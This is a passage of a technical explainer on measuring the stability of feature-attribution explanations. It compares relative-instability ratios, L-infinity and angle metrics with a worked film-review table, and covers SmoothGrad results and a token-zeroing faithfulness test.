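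Agarwal and colleagues offer three divisors: the relative change in the input, the relative change in the model's internal representation, and the change in its raw output scores. For each, they take the largest ratio over many small perturbations that keep the predicted class:

instability = max of ‖(E − E′) / E‖ / max(chosen change, c)

The division by E is word by word, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. L-infinity distance fits this formula directly, giving the largest relative change in any word's score. However, this gives unimportant words too much weight. If "film" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the change is 100%, while a drop in "brilliant" from 0.8 to 0.5 is only 38%. Dividing the ordinary L-infinity distance by the length of E would avoid this. For cosine similarity, the angle is a better numerator than the cosine distance, which shrinks too fast for small edits.

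The table applies the output version to the film review, with the ordinary L-infinity distance and the angle in degrees.

| Change | Change in output | Angle / output change | L-infinity / output change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: every score halves | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: only "brilliant" drops, to 0.2 | 0.6 | 61 | 1.0 |
| C: every word moves by 0.3 | 0.3 | 137 | 1.0 |
| "Brilliant" and "funny" trade scores | 0 | set by c | set by c |

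Changes B and C tie by L-infinity, although C's angle ratio is more than twice B's. In the last row the output doesn't change, so the result depends on the constant c. The L-infinity ratio is 40 if c is 0.01 and 400 if c is 0.001. Completeness sets a minimum for the L-infinity distance but not for the angle. If the output changes by D and the text has n words, at least one score must change by D/n or more, but the angle can still be zero, as in change A.

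Dividing the change in attribution by the change in the model's internal representation is the most direct attempt to allow for changes in the model's reasoning. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and a representation can change in ways that don't affect the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues compared six explanation methods and a random control on data about loans, bail and income. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, was the most stable when they divided by the change in representation or output. In *Rethinking Robustness*, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the worst at predicting how the output responds when features are removed. An explanation can therefore have a low ratio even if it doesn't reflect what the model is doing.

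Testing each explanation on its own input helps show whether a shift comes from the model or from the explanation. *XU-RS* set the embedding of the top-ranked token to zero and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 medical exam questions per model, the change exceeded that for randomly chosen tokens by an average of 0.038 for one model and 0.045 for another. If the explanations before and after an edit both pass such a test, the model has probably changed what it relies on. If only the original passes, the shift is more likely to come from an error in the new explanation, though zeroing a token can also create an input unlike those the model was trained on.
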